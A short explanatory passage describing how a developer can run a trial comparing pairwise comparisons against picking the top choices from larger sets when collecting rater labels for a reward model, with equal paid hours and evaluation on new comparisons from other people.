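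A developer can run a small trial to find out whether comparing pairs or choosing from larger sets produces a better reward model. One group of raters compares pairs, another picks the top two of four or five options, and both work the same number of paid hours. The developer trains a reward model on each group's choices and tests both models on new comparisons from other people. Saving the full set of options shown for each choice lets the developer try a different choice model later without paying for new labels.
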